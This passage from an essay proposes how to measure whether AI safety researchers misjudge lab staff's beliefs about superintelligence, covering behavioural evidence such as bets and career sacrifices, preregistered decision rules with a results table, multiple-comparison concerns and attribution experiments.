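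An engineer who refuses the bet may just dislike gambling, or not want to owe a stranger money for a decade. The two sides would also need a judge to decide whether superintelligence had arrived, and RobertM and his commenters might not agree on one. But accepting the bet would be good evidence of belief, and so would a difference in acceptance rates between two labs whose staff received identical offers.

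What people choose to work on is imperfect evidence for the fourth sense. Michael and colleagues point out that early-career researchers may avoid a topic they consider important if they think their community doesn't value it. At a lab, managers also assign much of the work, and working on recursive self-improvement has become prestigious. The most informative choices are those that involve a sacrifice, such as giving up a promotion to join a less fashionable team.

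These measures are more useful alongside the survey than in place of it. Researchers could compare staff of similar age and pay who gave different answers about 2036. If the believers had changed jobs, accepted bets and rearranged their savings much more often than the doubters, their answers would reflect beliefs they act on. If the two groups behaved identically, most of the believers would be like Dana, who gives a date when asked but doesn't act on it.

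### Results to fix in advance

Whoever runs these studies should publish the rules for interpreting them before collecting any answers, so that neither side can pick out the results it likes. Five senses, four companies and four roles give 80 possible errors to test for, and even if safety researchers were right every time, about four would look statistically significant by chance. The people running the studies should therefore choose one main result in advance. The result for the question about 2036, with the four labs weighted by headcount, is a good candidate because that question is less vague than the others.

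They should also collect the predictions before publishing any of the staff's answers. Bursztyn and Yang report that telling people what others really think generally corrects their misperceptions, so predictions from safety researchers who had seen the answers would not show whether they had misjudged the staff beforehand.

The rules could be as follows, where the *agreed range* is the span of true shares that both sides accept as possible once they have allowed for chance and for the people who didn't reply:

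| Result | What it would count for |
|---|---|
| The mean prediction is at least 10 points above the top of the agreed range | The overestimation claim |
| The mean prediction is at least 10 points below the bottom of the agreed range | The underestimation claim |
| The mean prediction is within 10 points of every share in the agreed range | Neither claim, because safety researchers are roughly right |
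| Anything else | Neither claim, because the question is still open |

The 10-point margin is a matter of judgment, but an error of 3 points would hardly change how anyone talks to a lab engineer. In the illustrative case, 40% of staff reply. If we assume that between 15% and 50% of the rest agree, the overestimate is at least 16 points, or about 12 after allowing for chance. This exceeds the margin, so it would support the overestimation claim. Without an assumption about the staff who didn't reply, the same answers would leave the question open.

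The same rules would apply separately to each of the five senses of taking superintelligence seriously. If safety researchers overestimated how many staff expect superintelligence by the end of 2036 but underestimated how many consider it dangerous, the claim that they overestimate the labs' seriousness would be right in the first sense and wrong in the second. The reverse would be true of the claim that they underestimate it. If they overestimated belief at OpenAI and underestimated it at Google DeepMind, the conclusion would need to name the companies rather than refer to "the labs".

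The attribution experiment would support the charge of a double standard only if safety researchers trusted the engineer more than the academic by a margin clearly larger than the real difference between the two. To support the overestimation claim as well, it would also have to show that they overrated the engineer. If the gap in trust were close to the real difference, the charge of a double standard would fail, even if the paired survey showed that safety researchers' estimates were 25 points too high.

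Defenders of both claims should also write down the numbers they expect and the exact wording of the questions. The forecast that no more than 50 lab employees would publicly ask for a shutdown was specific, but nobody could score it against a statement that asked for something milder. Each side should forecast the share of lab staff who expect superintelligence by the end of 2036, and the average of safety researchers' guesses at that share. If both sides forecast nearly the same share of lab staff, they disagree only about safety researchers, and they could settle that by surveying 150 of them.
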